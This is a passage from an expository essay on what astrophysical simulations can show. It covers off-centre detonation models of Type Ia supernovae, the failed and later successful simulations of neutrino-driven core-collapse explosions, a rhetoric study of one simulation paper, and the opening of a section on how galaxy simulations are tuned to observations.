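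Röpke and colleagues ran six three-dimensional simulations, starting the flame as single balls, clusters of small balls or teardrop shapes, and none came near a detonation. Two released more than the star's binding energy of 5.2 × 10⁴³ joules, so the star came apart and the streams never met. In the other four the streams collided, but the temperature peaked between 0.28 and 1.34 billion kelvins, in material at least ten times too thin to detonate.

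They gave two reasons. A flame in three dimensions can wrinkle in more directions, so it burns more fuel and the star expands further. The streams may also focus less sharply when nothing forces them to meet on an axis. One pair of runs supports the second reason. Both released about 10⁴³ joules, but the collision reached 2.92 billion kelvins in two dimensions and 1.34 billion in three. The two runs also used different ignition shapes and different subgrid rules for turbulence, which could account for some of the temperature difference.

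The failures also depended on the grid. In three dimensions, the ball lit 200 kilometres off centre burned more than the one lit at 100, the reverse of the two-dimensional pattern. The team attributed this to the coarser cells used for the more distant ball. They concluded that the mechanism was not robust and might not occur in nature, though they had explored only some of the possible starting states.

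### Two rules for a flame

The Chicago group responded with its own three-dimensional simulations. *Three-Dimensional Simulations of the Deflagration Phase of the Gravitationally Confined Detonation Model* (Jordan, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) describes seven simulated stars, each ignited in a single ball 16 to 50 kilometres in radius, 20 to 100 kilometres from the star's centre. In all seven, the fuel exceeded a density of 10 tonnes per cubic centimetre and a temperature of 2 billion kelvins, both above the thresholds in the study the group was answering.

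The fuel reached the required density through a step that was not in the 2004 account. The collision itself heated the fuel to more than 3 billion kelvins, but only at densities between 0.1 and 1 tonne per cubic centimetre, which Jordan and colleagues judged too low. It also produced two jets. One shot away from the star at about 40,000 kilometres per second, while the other ran into the surface, stalled and squeezed the hot fuel ahead of it to the required density. The group therefore reached the 2004 conclusion through a different mechanism, and the later runs do not confirm the original claim that the collision alone is enough.

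Röpke and colleagues had not mentioned any jets, but the larger difference was in how much fuel burned on the way out. For an identical start, a ball 25 kilometres in radius and 100 kilometres off centre, their star released about nine times as much energy as Chicago's. The likely cause is the rule for a flame that no grid can resolve. The Röpke group assumed that swirls smaller than a cell wrinkle the flame and speed it up. In their three-dimensional runs the flame moves at

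$$s = s_0\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\frac{q}{s_0}\right)^2}$$

where $s_0$ is the speed of a calm flame and $q$ the estimated speed of the unresolved swirls. If the swirls move ten times as fast as a calm flame, the flame burns through the fuel about twelve times as fast.

Jordan and colleagues assumed that the large, visible motions set the rate of burning and that small swirls add little. They only kept the flame from falling below a minimum speed,

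$$s_{\min} = 0.5\sqrt{0.06\,A\,g\,\Delta x}$$

where $A$ is the density contrast between fuel and ash, $g$ is gravity, $\Delta x$ is the width of a cell and 0.06 is a number they had calibrated. The purpose of the minimum is to stop turbulence from tearing apart the artificially thick flame. They switched it off in the region of the collision so that it would not add false heat there.

This difference can also explain why the Röpke group's results changed so much with the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, but not in two, large swirls break up into ever smaller ones, which speed up the flame under the Röpke rule. The Chicago rule leaves out the small swirls, and the Chicago group's results in two and three dimensions agreed.

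Neither group could test its rule on a white dwarf. Jordan and colleagues supported theirs with simulations in which the burning rate stayed the same when the resolution changed by a factor of four. Their own runs at resolutions of 6 and 8 kilometres also released similar amounts of energy. They still described the right treatment of turbulent burning as an open question. So whether the star exploded depended on a part of the model that was only partly calibrated.

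Even if the Chicago rule is right, the mechanism no longer explains an ordinary supernova. A star that has barely expanded is still dense when the detonation sweeps through it. Jordan and colleagues expected such an explosion to make 1.00 to 1.27 solar masses of iron-group elements, most of it nickel, while normal Type Ia supernovae make roughly 0.4 to 0.6 solar masses of radioactive nickel. A weak deflagration leads to a strong collision but an explosion that is too bright, while a strong deflagration expands the star enough to give the right brightness, but then the collision fails.

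The group later changed the starting state in Jordan, Graziani and colleagues (2012), *The Detonation Mechanism of the Pulsationally-Assisted Gravitationally-Confined Detonation Model*. They lit clusters of points instead of one ball, so that the deflagration released 38 to 78 per cent of the energy needed to unbind the star. The star expanded so much that the collision did not set off a detonation. But it then fell back under its own gravity and squeezed the mixture of ash and fuel until it met the conditions for detonation in all three runs. The predicted energy and nickel came closer to observed values. However, the best simulations of the simmering phase favour a single ignition point. Jordan and colleagues replied that only a few such simulations exist, and that a cluster can also represent a flame distorted by the star's churning.

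### A closer look at the ignition

In these comparisons the researchers checked temperatures and densities against thresholds. Seitenzahl, Meakin and colleagues (2009), who included several members of the Chicago group, examined the ignition itself in *Initiation of the detonation in the gravitationally confined detonation model*. They took one two-dimensional run, refined the grid around the tip of the inward jet shortly before the expected detonation, and compared cell sizes of 4 kilometres and 500, 250 and 125 metres.

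A detonation can start in fuel whose temperature falls gradually with distance. The hottest part ignites first, then its neighbours in turn, and if the timing is right, their pressure waves add up to a self-sustaining shock. If the temperature falls too steeply, the shock runs ahead of the burning and dies out. At a density of 10 tonnes per cubic centimetre, the region of gradual temperature change must be a few kilometres long.

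The program could not represent a sudden jump in temperature and smeared it over three or four cells. With 4-kilometre cells, the jump became a gradual change over 12 to 16 kilometres, and the fuel detonated. Seitenzahl and colleagues called that detonation an artefact of the grid and concluded that the detonations in earlier low-resolution studies were "largely numerical". With the 8-kilometre cells used in 2004, the same smearing would cover at least 24 kilometres.

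The fuel also detonated in the runs with cells of 500 and 250 metres, after a pressure wave had passed through it and made the temperature gradient gentler. In the finest run, the same wave crossed a similar pocket of fuel without detonating it, and there had still been no detonation when the team stopped the run for lack of computing time. They called the trend "somewhat disconcerting" but gave reasons why a detonation might come later: the jet was still moving into denser fuel, the wave was still converging on the axis, and the small swirls that could blend ash and fuel had had little time to form.

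A completed run therefore shows that one step can lead to the next under a given starting state, set of rules and grid. Nobody could have told from words alone that the surface layers would stay close to the star and collide violently. But an assumption can also produce effects that seem to come from the physics. The imposed axis made the streams converge, and the coarse cells supplied the gentle gradient that a detonation needs. Any reader of the 2004 paper could question the axis, because the paper stated it. The effect of the cells was discovered only when people with the program and the computing time repeated the collision with cells up to 64 times finer than in 2004.

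### The light of a real supernova

The mechanism can also fail to match real supernovae. In *Three-dimensional simulations of gravitationally confined detonations compared to observations of SN 1991T*, Seitenzahl, Kromer and colleagues (2016) assumed that the detonation happens and asked what astronomers would see. They compared the result with SN 1991T, an unusually bright supernova that appeared in 1991. Similar ones make up a few per cent of all Type Ia supernovae. SN 1991T seemed the natural match because its early light showed iron in the fast outer debris, where a rising bubble would put it.

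The team chose conditions that favoured the mechanism. They lit the star 200 kilometres off centre, near the upper limit of what they thought defensible, and let the fuel detonate at 1 tonne per cubic centimetre and 1 billion kelvins, although more realistic thresholds are about 10 tonnes and 2 billion. When one cell met the lower thresholds, 2.37 seconds after ignition, they started the detonation by hand and followed it until the star had flown apart. Then they computed the light that would reach observers in different directions.

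The model produced 0.74 solar masses of radioactive nickel, close to the 0.78 that astronomers had inferred for SN 1991T, but little else fitted well. Before the supernova reached full brightness, the simulated light showed calcium, sulphur and silicon too strongly. The model also put stable iron in the fast outer debris, whereas observations of SN 1991T suggest it is in the slow inner part.

The simulated supernova also looked very different from different sides, because the bubble had left most of its ash on the side where it broke out, and this ash blocks blue and ultraviolet light. At some wavelengths the brightness varied up to tenfold with viewing direction, which does not fit observed supernovae. The simulation matched them best when viewed from the side where the detonation began, through a gap in the ash. But an observer is more than thirty times as likely to look through the ash,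 and astronomers know of no common class of supernovae with that appearance.

Seitenzahl and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is probably not a good explanation of SN 1991T, but left open whether it could explain rarer events. The layer of ash and the lopsided debris are stronger evidence against it than another failed ignition would be, because they follow from the mechanism itself and would remain if someone found a better rule for the flame.

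They also reported an objection to the collision from García-Senz and colleagues, who had argued earlier in 2016 that the star's rotation deflects the streams, as the Earth's rotation deflects winds, and so breaks the symmetry the detonation depends on. A white dwarf that has gained mass from a companion is likely to rotate.

### Type Ia mechanisms today

The strongest recent evidence favours an explosion that starts at the surface of a lighter white dwarf. In a double detonation, a thin layer of helium on the surface detonates first. The burning wraps round the star and sends a shock inward, and the shock converges near the centre and detonates the carbon. The star need not be near the Chandrasekhar limit, and no slow flame comes first. Ferrand, Pakmor and colleagues (2025), in *The role of the secondary white dwarf in a double-degenerate double-detonation explosion*, describe a version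 in which a second white dwarf supplies the helium.

A study published in 2025 reported two separate shells of calcium in SNR 0509−67.5, the debris of a young supernova in a neighbouring galaxy. The helium layer and the outer part of the carbon core can each leave calcium, so two detonations would be expected to produce two shells. Light from the explosion that reflected off dust and arrived centuries late had already shown that it resembled SN 1991T. So the clearest trace of the rival mechanism, double detonation, comes from the kind of supernova that had seemed the best candidate for a gravitationally confined detonation.

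Simulations of double detonation also depend on manual intervention by the modellers. Ferrand and colleagues used runs in which the first white dwarf explodes and its blast ignites the helium on the second. The carbon in the second star did not detonate. The modellers thought that the conditions were probably right but the grid was too coarse, so in a repeat run they raised the temperature by hand until the carbon detonated. The two versions produced similar light, so ordinary observations of a supernova may not show whether the second star exploded.

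The first ignition is uncertain too. Rajavel, Townsley and Shen (*Stream-Driven Ignition of a Realistic Undisturbed Helium Shell on a White Dwarf*, 2026) simulated a stream of helium striking a white dwarf in two dimensions, with cells no finer than about 10 kilometres. The helium ignited in every case, and in all but one the detonation could spread across the surface. In the group's previous study, the detonation had spread only in unrealistically dense helium layers, and they suspected that their simplified boundary between the helium and the core was the cause.

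Callan, Shingles and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional NLTE radiative transfer for a double detonation Type Ia explosion model*, recomputed the light from a simulated double detonation with a more detailed treatment of the atoms in the debris. The predicted light came closer to that of normal Type Ia supernovae. Viewed from many directions, however, the debris still absorbs too much blue light, which suggests that the model's helium layer, at 0.02 solar masses, is too heavy.

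Heavy white dwarfs are also still candidates, and there is a new answer to the old question of how a flame in one becomes a detonation. Patel, Dongre and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Principles Turbulence-Driven Deflagration-to-Detonation Transition Mechanism* that earlier modellers had to choose when the detonation began, often by fixing a density at which the flame would change, and could tune this choice to get a variety of outcomes. Patel and colleagues replaced it with a criterion that one of them, Alexei Poludnenko, had earlier developed with others from theory, simulated flames and laboratory experiments.

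The criterion is based on the top speed of a steady deflagration, which is the speed of sound in the ash divided by the ratio of the fuel's density to the ash's. That ratio is about 1.2 to 2 in a white dwarf, so the limit is between half and about four fifths of the speed of sound. When turbulence folds the flame so much that it burns faster than this limit, the burning releases energy faster than sound waves can carry the pressure away. Shocks then form and can grow into a detonation.

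Patel and colleagues simulated six stars in three dimensions, with different central densities and ignition patterns. All six detonated while the ash was still rising inside the star. If this is right, the surface collision in the 2004 simulation would not happen in such stars. One of the six began with a single burning ball 100 kilometres off centre, much like the Chicago runs of 2008.

The new criterion removed a free choice, but its results matched ordinary supernovae less well than the earlier models could. The six simulated stars detonated early, before they had expanded much, and made 0.79 to 1.11 solar masses of radioactive nickel. Their light resembled that of SN 1999aa, an unusually bright supernova. The smallest cells in the simulations were 4 kilometres wide, so the program still had to estimate the turbulence around the flame with a calibrated subgrid formula. Patel and colleagues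 also consider part of the criterion necessary but not sufficient for a detonation, and they leave for later work the question of how a detonation might be delayed or fail.

White dwarfs may not all explode by the same mechanism. The chemical make-up of 3C 397, a supernova remnant in our galaxy, suggests that it came from a white dwarf near the Chandrasekhar limit. But the Gaia satellite has found white dwarfs moving so fast that they are probably the surviving companions of lighter white dwarfs that exploded. Callan and colleagues write that the explosion mechanisms and the stars behind them "remain a mystery". Rajavel and colleagues still list the gravitationally confined detonation among the proposals for heavy white dwarfs.

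## Collapsing stars and the simulations that failed to explode

Massive stars also explode, but by a different process from white dwarfs. For decades, simulations of them kept ending in collapse without an explosion. Astronomers see such stars explode, so the simulations had to be missing something. The case therefore tests Kadanoff's internal check, his claim that simulating an incomplete explanation reveals the gap because the program cannot carry the explanation through to the end.

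### Collapse, bounce and a stalled shock

A star born with more than about eight times the Sun's mass fuses heavier and heavier elements until it has a core of iron, which releases no energy when it fuses. The pressure of tightly packed electrons holds the core up. Burning in the layer above keeps adding iron until the core is so dense that its nuclei begin to capture electrons. This weakens the support, and the core collapses within a few hundred milliseconds.

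The collapse ends when the matter is as dense as an atomic nucleus, more than 200 million tonnes per cubic centimetre. The core overshoots that density slightly, rebounds and sends out a shock wave with about 10⁴⁴ joules, roughly the energy of a supernova. But the shock has to pass through iron that is still falling, and it loses its energy as it breaks up the nuclei and as neutrinos escape. It stalls within milliseconds and then stays 100 to 200 kilometres from the centre, while the layers above keep falling through it onto the new neutron star.

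Most researchers think that neutrinos restart the shock. The idea goes back to Colgate and White in 1966, and Bethe and Wilson gave it its modern form in 1985. An energy budget makes it plausible in a few lines. Squeezing a core of mass $M$ into a radius $R$ releases roughly

$$E \approx \frac{GM^2}{R}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. For 1.4 solar masses and 12 kilometres this is about 4 × 10⁴⁶ joules, some four hundred times what a typical supernova needs. The neutron star radiates neutrinos at several times 10⁴⁵ joules per second, and the gas behind the shock absorbs about 10 per cent of the relevant kinds, according to Müller and Sykes (2026), in *Core-collapse supernovae and supernova neutrinos*. At that rate, the gas collects the energy of a supernova in a fraction of a second. Detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos from a supernova in 1987, SN 1987A. They confirmed that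 a core had collapsed, but they were too few to show what revived the shock.

The estimate leaves out time. Gas that falls through the shock first crosses a region where it gains energy from neutrinos, and then sinks to a hotter layer near the neutron star, where it radiates the energy away again. The shock revives only if

$$\frac{t_{\text{adv}}}{t_{\text{heat}}} \gtrsim 1$$

where $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the time the gas spends in the heating region and $t_{\text{heat}}$ is the time neutrinos need to give it enough energy to escape the star's gravity. The energy budget supplies neither number, so the modellers had to compute them.

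### Round stars

The simulations that need the least computing treat the star as perfectly round, so each cell is a whole spherical shell. Wilson's calculations in the 1980s did this, and the simulated stars exploded. In later versions, the stars exploded only if the modellers added a special kind of mixing inside the neutron star, which requires dense matter to have very particular properties.

Other simulated spherical stars did not explode, and for a long time nobody could say why. The programs treated neutrinos crudely, so the failures might have come from those approximations or from a physical process the modellers had left out. *Simulation of the Spherically Symmetric Stellar Core Collapse, Bounce, and Postbounce Evolution* describes a run that followed a star of 13 solar masses for 0.6 seconds after the bounce, using the full equation for how neutrinos travel and collide. The star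 still did not explode, which made the crude treatment of neutrinos a much less likely cause.

By 2002 it seemed firmly established that round simulations do not explode. Burrows and Thompson, in *The Mechanism of Core-Collapse Supernova Explosions*, judged that only something "large and major" could change this, not a correction of 10 or 20 per cent. Liebendörfer, in *Fifty-Nine Reasons for a Supernova to not Explode*, quoted an earlier abstract that reported failure under every assumption tried, and praised it for calling its subject gravitational collapse instead of a supernova explosion. The lightest stars turned out to be an exception, because neutrinos alone can blow them up even in round simulations.

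### A second dimension

In a spherically symmetric simulation, hot gas can never rise past cold gas, because each shell moves as one. In a real star, neutrinos heat the gas behind the shock from below, as a stove heats a pan of water, so the gas should churn. In the 1990s several groups allowed this by simulating stars that were symmetric only around an axis. Hot plumes pushed the shock outwards, cold gas sank to where the heating was strongest, and stars that had failed to explode in spherical simulations exploded.

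To simulate a second dimension, these groups had simplified their treatment of neutrinos. They lumped neutrinos of all energies together, whereas the better simulations of perfectly round stars followed each range of energies separately. Burrows and Thompson also noted that the explosions did not reproduce the observed neutron-star masses, chemical elements and energies all at once.

In 2003 Buras, Rampp and colleagues, in *Improved Models of Stellar Core Collapse and Still no Explosions*, simulated stars of 11.2, 15 and 20 solar masses in two dimensions with careful neutrino physics. The gas churned, but none of the stars exploded. The team concluded that "gross simplifications" in the treatment of neutrinos had favoured explosions in earlier simulations. They suspected that their own models failed to explode because of how they represented the properties of dense matter, the reactions between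 neutrinos and matter or the structure of the star before collapse, or because they lacked a third dimension. They also acknowledged that the neutrino idea might be wrong.

### A star without neutrinos

At about the same time, Blondin, Mezzacappa and DeMarino took the opposite approach in *Stability of Standing Accretion Shocks, With an Eye Toward Core Collapse Supernovae* and left out most of the physics. In their model, a simple gas fell at a constant rate onto a central mass, passed through a stationary shock and drained away at the inner edge of the grid. The model included no neutrinos or nuclear reactions. They chose a gas that would not churn on its own, so any disorder had to come from somewhere else. The only adjustable numbers were the stiffness of the gas and the radius of the inner edge.

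When the model was spherically symmetric, the shock was stable. The team dropped a shell three times as dense as its surroundings through it, and the shock bounced a few times. In all such tests, it settled back to within half a per cent of its original radius. In two dimensions, the team placed two rings of gas, 20 per cent denser than the rest, off centre in the falling material. The shock began to slosh from pole to pole and finally spread outwards in two lobes. Scaled to a real star, its average radius tripled in the last 0.36 seconds of the run.

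The cause is a feedback loop. Where the shock tilts, the gas that crosses it veers sideways and forms swirls. The swirls drift down towards the inner edge and send pressure waves back up, which tilt the shock further. Behind a flat shock the swirls would drift away, but around a star they stay confined. Physicists now call this the standing accretion shock instability. Foglizzo had described a similar loop in 2002 for gas falling into a black hole.

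The sloshing redistributes energy without adding any. At the start, gravity bound all the gas behind the shock. Later, some of the gas had enough energy to escape, and the rest was bound more tightly. Blondin and colleagues therefore suggested that the instability could power part of an explosion without help from neutrinos.

The model was small enough to check easily. The team replaced the drain at the inner edge with a solid wall and a thin cooling layer, and the shock behaved the same way. They varied the two adjustable numbers and found the instability every time, though it grew more slowly in softer gas and in a narrower space. They warned that both conditions might limit its growth in real stars. They also suspected that the imposed axis had caused the two lobes, and did not know whether the instability would survive in three dimensions.

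Blondin and colleagues also pointed out that two of the exploding runs of the 1990s had covered only a 90-degree wedge of the star, in which the shock cannot slosh from pole to pole. Buras and colleagues had used wedges of about the same size, but had not suspected this as a reason their simulations failed to explode. Later two-dimensional runs with their program did explode, often with strong sloshing, though the program had changed in other ways too. The runs of the 1990s had thus left out a motion that helps the shock, while their neutrinos probably helped it too much. Their main conclusion, that churning helps neutrinos to revive the shock, has held up, but the explosions were weak evidence for it.

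More complete simulations, including three-dimensional ones, have since found the instability again. It helps push the shock outwards, which gives neutrinos more time to heat the gas. Later work has given less support to the suggestion that it could drive explosions. Janka (2025) writes in the review *Long-Term Multidimensional Models of Core-Collapse Supernovae* that a successful explosion still depends on neutrinos delivering enough energy.

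### The same instability in a basin of water

Because the bare model has so few ingredients, researchers could look for the instability in a laboratory. The stalled shock resembles the hydraulic jump in a kitchen sink, the ring where fast, shallow water spreading from the tap suddenly becomes slower and deeper. The equations for shallow water have the same form as those for a certain kind of gas, with water depth in place of gas density and surface waves in place of sound.

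Foglizzo, Masset and colleagues (2011), in *A Shallow Water Analogue of the Standing Accretion Shock Instability*, reversed the flow in the sink. They let water run inwards from a ring 32 centimetres in radius, down a curved surface that imitated the pull of the neutron star, and into an upright pipe 4 centimetres in radius. The jump formed about 20 centimetres from the centre. When they increased the flow, the jump began to oscillate back and forth or as a rotating spiral. A light bar floating near the centre turned in the opposite direction to the spiral, as simulations of collapsing stars had predicted for the gas.

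The measured period agreed closely with calculations from the shallow-water equations. The team had fitted one number in these equations, the friction with the surface, to a separate measurement of steady flow, so the agreement counts as evidence. One oscillation in the basin lasted about 3 seconds. If the basin is scaled up about a million times to the size of a star, the period becomes 42 milliseconds, comparable to the periods in simulated supernovae.

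The experiment validates the feedback loop but provides little evidence about real explosions. Water corresponds to a much stiffer gas than the one behind a supernova shock, it has no neutrinos, and its flow is nearly flat. In a star, the drifting gas carries differences in heat content that can also feed the loop, and shallow water has no equivalent. *The explosion mechanism of core-collapse supernovae* (2015) describes how the instability appears despite these differences.

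### The third dimension and some small corrections

Two-dimensional simulations that modeled neutrinos carefully gave mixed results. *Ascertaining the Core Collapse Supernova Mechanism* (2007) called them "heartening" after the uniform failures of spherical models. In *Axisymmetric Ab Initio Core-Collapse Supernova Simulations of 12-25 M_sol Stars* (2012), all four stars began to explode about a fifth of a second after the bounce. Three other programs, which used Newtonian gravity without general-relativistic corrections, produced no neutrino-driven explosions.

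One of these three, called VULCAN, did produce late, weak explosions of another kind. In its runs the neutron star vibrated so strongly that sound waves drove the shock outwards. Although the program simulated the whole process through to an explosion, independent simulations found the sound waves far too weak to matter.

Some of the neutrino-driven explosions also happened partly because of the grid. As in the Chicago simulation of 2004, the axis of symmetry steered the flow. Sloshing along the axis and neutrino heating near the poles strengthened each other, and some programs exaggerated this effect by letting neutrinos travel only straight outwards. Turbulence also behaves differently in two dimensions, which is at least part of why simulated stars explode more easily in two dimensions than in three, according to *Three-dimensional Core-Collapse Supernova Simulations* (2026).

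Three-dimensional simulations need about a hundred times as much computing as two-dimensional ones. The first three-dimensional runs that modelled neutrinos carefully exploded less readily. *Recent Progress on Ascertaining the Core Collapse Supernova Explosion Mechanism* (2015) discussed what continued failure would mean: essential physics might be missing, the modelling might be inadequate, or both. Later simulations did produce explosions, first for a few stars and then for large sets of stars from about 9 to 100 solar masses, but in several cases the explosion depended on a detail of the simulation.

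Janka, whose group in Garching developed the VERTEX program, describes some of these cases. A simulated star of 20 solar masses exploded only after the modellers slightly lowered the rate at which neutrinos scatter off protons and neutrons, to allow for a possible contribution from strange quarks. Neutrinos then escape a little more easily, so the neutron star shrinks faster, becomes hotter and radiates more energetic neutrinos. Burrows and Thompson had been right that no such correction would make a round star explode. But once the extra dimensions had brought a star close to exploding, a small correction could determine whether it did.

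Simulated stars of 18 and 18.88 solar masses exploded only when their modellers also simulated the last minutes before collapse in three dimensions. Oxygen burning stirs the layer above the core, and when this uneven layer falls through the shock, its density varies by more than 20 per cent. The shock pushes out where the falling gas is thin. Buras and colleagues tested unevenness in 2003, with random variations of 1 per cent in the collapsing star, and saw no effect. Their test was sound, but it covered only variations much weaker than those that later proved decisive. Even strong unevenness does not always change the outcome. *Three-dimensional Core-Collapse Supernova Simulations* mentions one study in which it turned a failure into an explosion, and another in which it only strengthened the heating.

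Words alone would not have settled some of these questions. The effect of a shrinking neutron star is a good example. For a round star, Müller and Sykes give the radius at which the shock stalls as

$$R_{\text{sh}} \propto \frac{(L\,T^2)^{4/9}\,R^{16/9}}{\dot M^{2/3}\,M^{1/3}}$$

where $L$ is the power of the neutrinos that do the heating, $T$, $R$ and $M$ are the temperature, radius and mass of the neutron star, and $\dot M$ is the rate at which gas falls in. If the neutron star shrinks by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, the shock falls back by about 17 per cent. But a smaller neutron star is hotter, and if $LT^2$ rises by about half, the shock stays where it was. One can therefore argue in words that shrinking hinders the explosion or that it helps. Simulations came down on the side of helping, partly because stronger heating also makes the gas churn harder. In three-dimensional runs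 of one star with five descriptions of dense matter, the explosion came earlier the faster the neutron star shrank.

### Agreement on a star that does not explode

Six groups simulated the same problem to find out how much the programs themselves caused the differences. In *Global Comparison of Core-Collapse Supernova Simulations in Spherical Symmetry*, O'Connor, Bollig and colleagues (2018) followed one spherical star of 20 solar masses for half a second after the bounce. All groups used the same starting star, nearly the same description of dense matter, and a simple, outdated set of neutrino reactions that every program could handle. The programs included VERTEX, FORNAX from Princeton and a version of FLASH, the Chicago code.

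Across the six programs, the shock's greatest radius ranged from 141 to 150 kilometres, and the peak heating differed by no more than about 5 per cent. The power of the neutrinos that matter less for the heating differed more, by up to 50 per cent at the end. In five programs the shock expanded briefly when a sharp drop in density between two layers of the star reached it, but the sixth program blurred this drop and showed no such expansion. The comparison led the FLASH team to change how their program refines its grid.

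The peak heating was about 10⁴⁵ joules per second, enough to supply the energy of a supernova in a tenth of a second. The shock still retreated because the gas did not stay in the heating region long enough. Nobody had expected this star to explode in a spherically symmetric simulation. O'Connor and colleagues did not rank the programs, partly because in many respects it was "unclear what the correct answer is".

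The results did not agree as closely on the more realistic problem. Janka compared results for four large sets of stars. Two came from spherical models that force explosions with an adjustable heat source, and two came from two-dimensional simulations.

| Model | Dimensions | Source of the explosion | Stars that exploded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUSH | one | extra heating, calibrated on SN 1987A | 79 of 97 (81%) |
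| P-HOTB | one | neutrino output, calibrated on SN 1987A | 90 of 157 (57%) |
| FORNAX | two | computed neutrino heating | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| VERTEX | two | computed neutrino heating | 73 of 177 (41%) |

The sets of stars differ somewhat, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But for the same stars, FORNAX produced explosions in many cases where VERTEX and a third program, ALCAR, did not. PUSH and P-HOTB also show that calibrating to a single supernova leaves much undetermined, since their developers tuned both to the same one.

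In FORNAX simulations, stars fail to explode mainly between about 12 and 15.5 solar masses. *The Overarching Framework of Core-Collapse Supernova Explosions* (2019) reports that in three dimensions the stars of 13 and 15 solar masses failed, even on a finer grid, while all the others exploded. Janka, who is a party to the dispute, rules out several explanations for the disagreement, including the resolution and a correction to the neutrino reactions. He concludes that nobody has identified the cause, and he does not claim that VERTEX is right. There is still no detailed comparison like the 2018 one for simulations in two or three dimensions.

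Astronomers have found few exploding stars that were born with more than 15 to 18 solar masses. Taken at face value, this fits poorly with the FORNAX simulations, in which stars explode throughout the upper mass range. But the birth masses of exploded stars are hard to work out from old images, and the shortage may be smaller than it looks.

Müller (2026), in *Core-Collapse Supernovae and their Gravitational Wave Signals*, reports that modern three-dimensional simulations broadly agree that neutrinos can drive explosions with plausible energies, but not on which stars explode, apart from some of the lightest. No simulation yet includes all the factors known to matter. For example, neutrinos change from one type to another on scales too small for any simulation of a whole core to capture. *Comparing explodability predictions from a parameter-optimized semi-analytic model with structure-based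 progenitor criteria* (2026) still describes the explosion mechanism as uncertain. It adjusts the free parameters of a simpler model to match the three-dimensional results, so any error in those results carries over to the simpler model.

### What a failed run shows

Researchers knew that real stars explode, so a failed simulation meant that something was wrong with its physics, grid, number of dimensions or starting state, but it did not show which. They learned more only by replacing one doubtful part at a time. For example, when they improved the neutrino physics, the spherical simulations still failed to explode. Their lists of possible causes were useful, but the 2003 list left out the size of the simulated wedge of the star, and one test of uneven stars was too weak to show that the unevenness mattered.

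The argument works less well for a single star. Some massive stars probably collapse into black holes without exploding, so a 13-solar-mass model that fails to explode may be correct. This makes the dispute between FORNAX and VERTEX harder to settle than the old question of whether any star explodes.

A simulated explosion deserves at least as much suspicion as a failed one, because it can come from errors that cancel. Post and Votta (2005), in *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm*, warn that if nobody has verified a code, its agreement with data is likely to be a coincidence. The supernova modellers also knew which result they wanted, and many of the additions they studied made explosions easier. Better evidence for the later simulations is that they give neutron stars a reasonable range of speeds and spin rates, even when the original star does not rotate. These speeds and spins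 follow from the lopsided flow, and nobody needed them to make a star explode.

### The drafts behind the bare model

Readers don't see many such choices that modellers make. Aimee Kendall Roundtree, who studies scientific writing, obtained a rare record of them for the 2003 paper on the unstable shock. Blondin and Mezzacappa gave her drafts, e-mails to one another and letters to the journal's reviewers, which she used in *The rhetoric of computer simulations in astrophysics* (Roundtree 2010). She also compared two versions of the program. She searched this material for the classical figures of rhetoric, the patterns of argument that ancient teachers of public speaking named.

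Roundtree found that an early draft explains why gas must be able to leave through the inner edge, and that a later draft omits the explanation. The early draft also notes that gas falls onto a real collapsing core at a decreasing rate, while the model keeps the rate constant, and states that this should not affect the conclusions. Roundtree identifies this as a concession, in which a speaker gives up a small point to protect a larger one. Comments in the code cite the papers behind its formulas, and some describe the scene to be simulated, such as a wind blowing a bubble. She thinks these comments invite users to check the program against its sources.

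She concludes that rhetorical decisions matter as much as sound evidence in making a simulation convincing, and that they may make some simulations better than others. Her material supports a narrower claim, that people have to argue in words for choices the computer cannot make for them, and that published papers leave out some of these arguments. The omissions fit Kadanoff's worry about weak steps that readers cannot see. But she studied one paper and did not compare it with a worse one, so she could not test whether better rhetoric makes a better simulation.

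Some of Roundtree's readings are also doubtful. The first draft rejects one way of setting the pressure at the inner edge because it would probably be "too noisy". She notes that later drafts present this decision more positively, but the published paper uses the rejected method, so the calculation had changed as well as the wording. Another sentence states that a numerical problem is worse in three dimensions than in two, but she explains it as reassurance that the problem is milder in three. The published paper contains no three-dimensional runs. Her example of abduction, the kind of reasoning that proposes an explanation for a fact, is a deduction about Socrates.

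Other researchers could soon check the paper's main claim without relying on its wording. The program was public, the grid had only 300 by 300 cells, and others found the instability with their own programs, in pencil-and-paper calculations and in an experiment in a basin of water. Few outsiders could do the same for a full three-dimensional explosion, because each simulated second takes more than ten million processor hours.

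Roundtree's most useful finding is that the published paper states that gas falls in at a constant rate but no longer concedes that the rate decreases in a real star. Only specialists would know this. Roundtree suggests that journals allow more space for such explanations, which would be worth doing whether or not one calls them rhetoric.

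## Galaxy formation and what tuning to observations supports

The dispute over the off-centre supernova depended largely on one uncertain rule for modelling a flame that no grid could resolve. Galaxy simulations need such rules for almost everything that stars and black holes do. Modellers openly adjust these rules until the simulated galaxies resemble real ones, so galaxy simulations are useful for examining what calibration can support.

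### What a cosmic volume leaves out

EAGLE is a set of simulations by the Virgo Consortium, a group of cosmologists. Schaye, Crain and colleagues (2014), in *The EAGLE project*, describe the largest run, which follows a cube of the universe that is now 326 million light years across. The run took about 4.5 million processor hours. The program represents matter as particles instead of dividing space into cells. The run uses 3.4 billion particles of gas and as many of dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity holds galaxies together.

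Each gas particle starts with the mass of 1.8 million Suns, so the program cannot represent individual stars. When gas becomes dense enough, the program turns a whole particle into a "star particle", which stands for millions of stars born together. Black holes are also too small to resolve, so the program places one in every sufficiently heavy halo (a clump of dark matter). Each starts with about 150,000 solar masses, a twelfth of the mass of a gas particle.

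Exploding massive stars and matter falling towards black holes release energy that can drive gas out of a galaxy or keep it too hot to form stars. Astronomers call this feedback. Without it, simulated galaxies are too compact and form too many stars too early.

The program has to add feedback through a subgrid rule. A supernova heats a few solar masses of debris to a very high temperature. Giving the same energy to a simulated gas particle hundreds of thousands of times heavier hardly raises its temperature, and the gas radiates the heat away before it can expand. EAGLE's rule therefore heats a particle by about 32 million degrees or not at all, choosing particles at random with odds that give the intended energy on average. The modellers set that energy through a number $f$, the energy supplied as a fraction of what supernovae provide.

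### Why the modellers have to supply the answer

Schaye and colleagues explain with a simple argument why nobody can leave $f$ to the computer. A galaxy that takes in more gas than it drives out accumulates gas, forms more stars and so drives out more. A galaxy that loses more than it takes in forms fewer stars. It settles where the two balance. If every solar mass of new stars drives out $\eta$ solar masses of gas, then

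$$\text{star formation rate} = \frac{\text{inflow}}{1+\eta}$$

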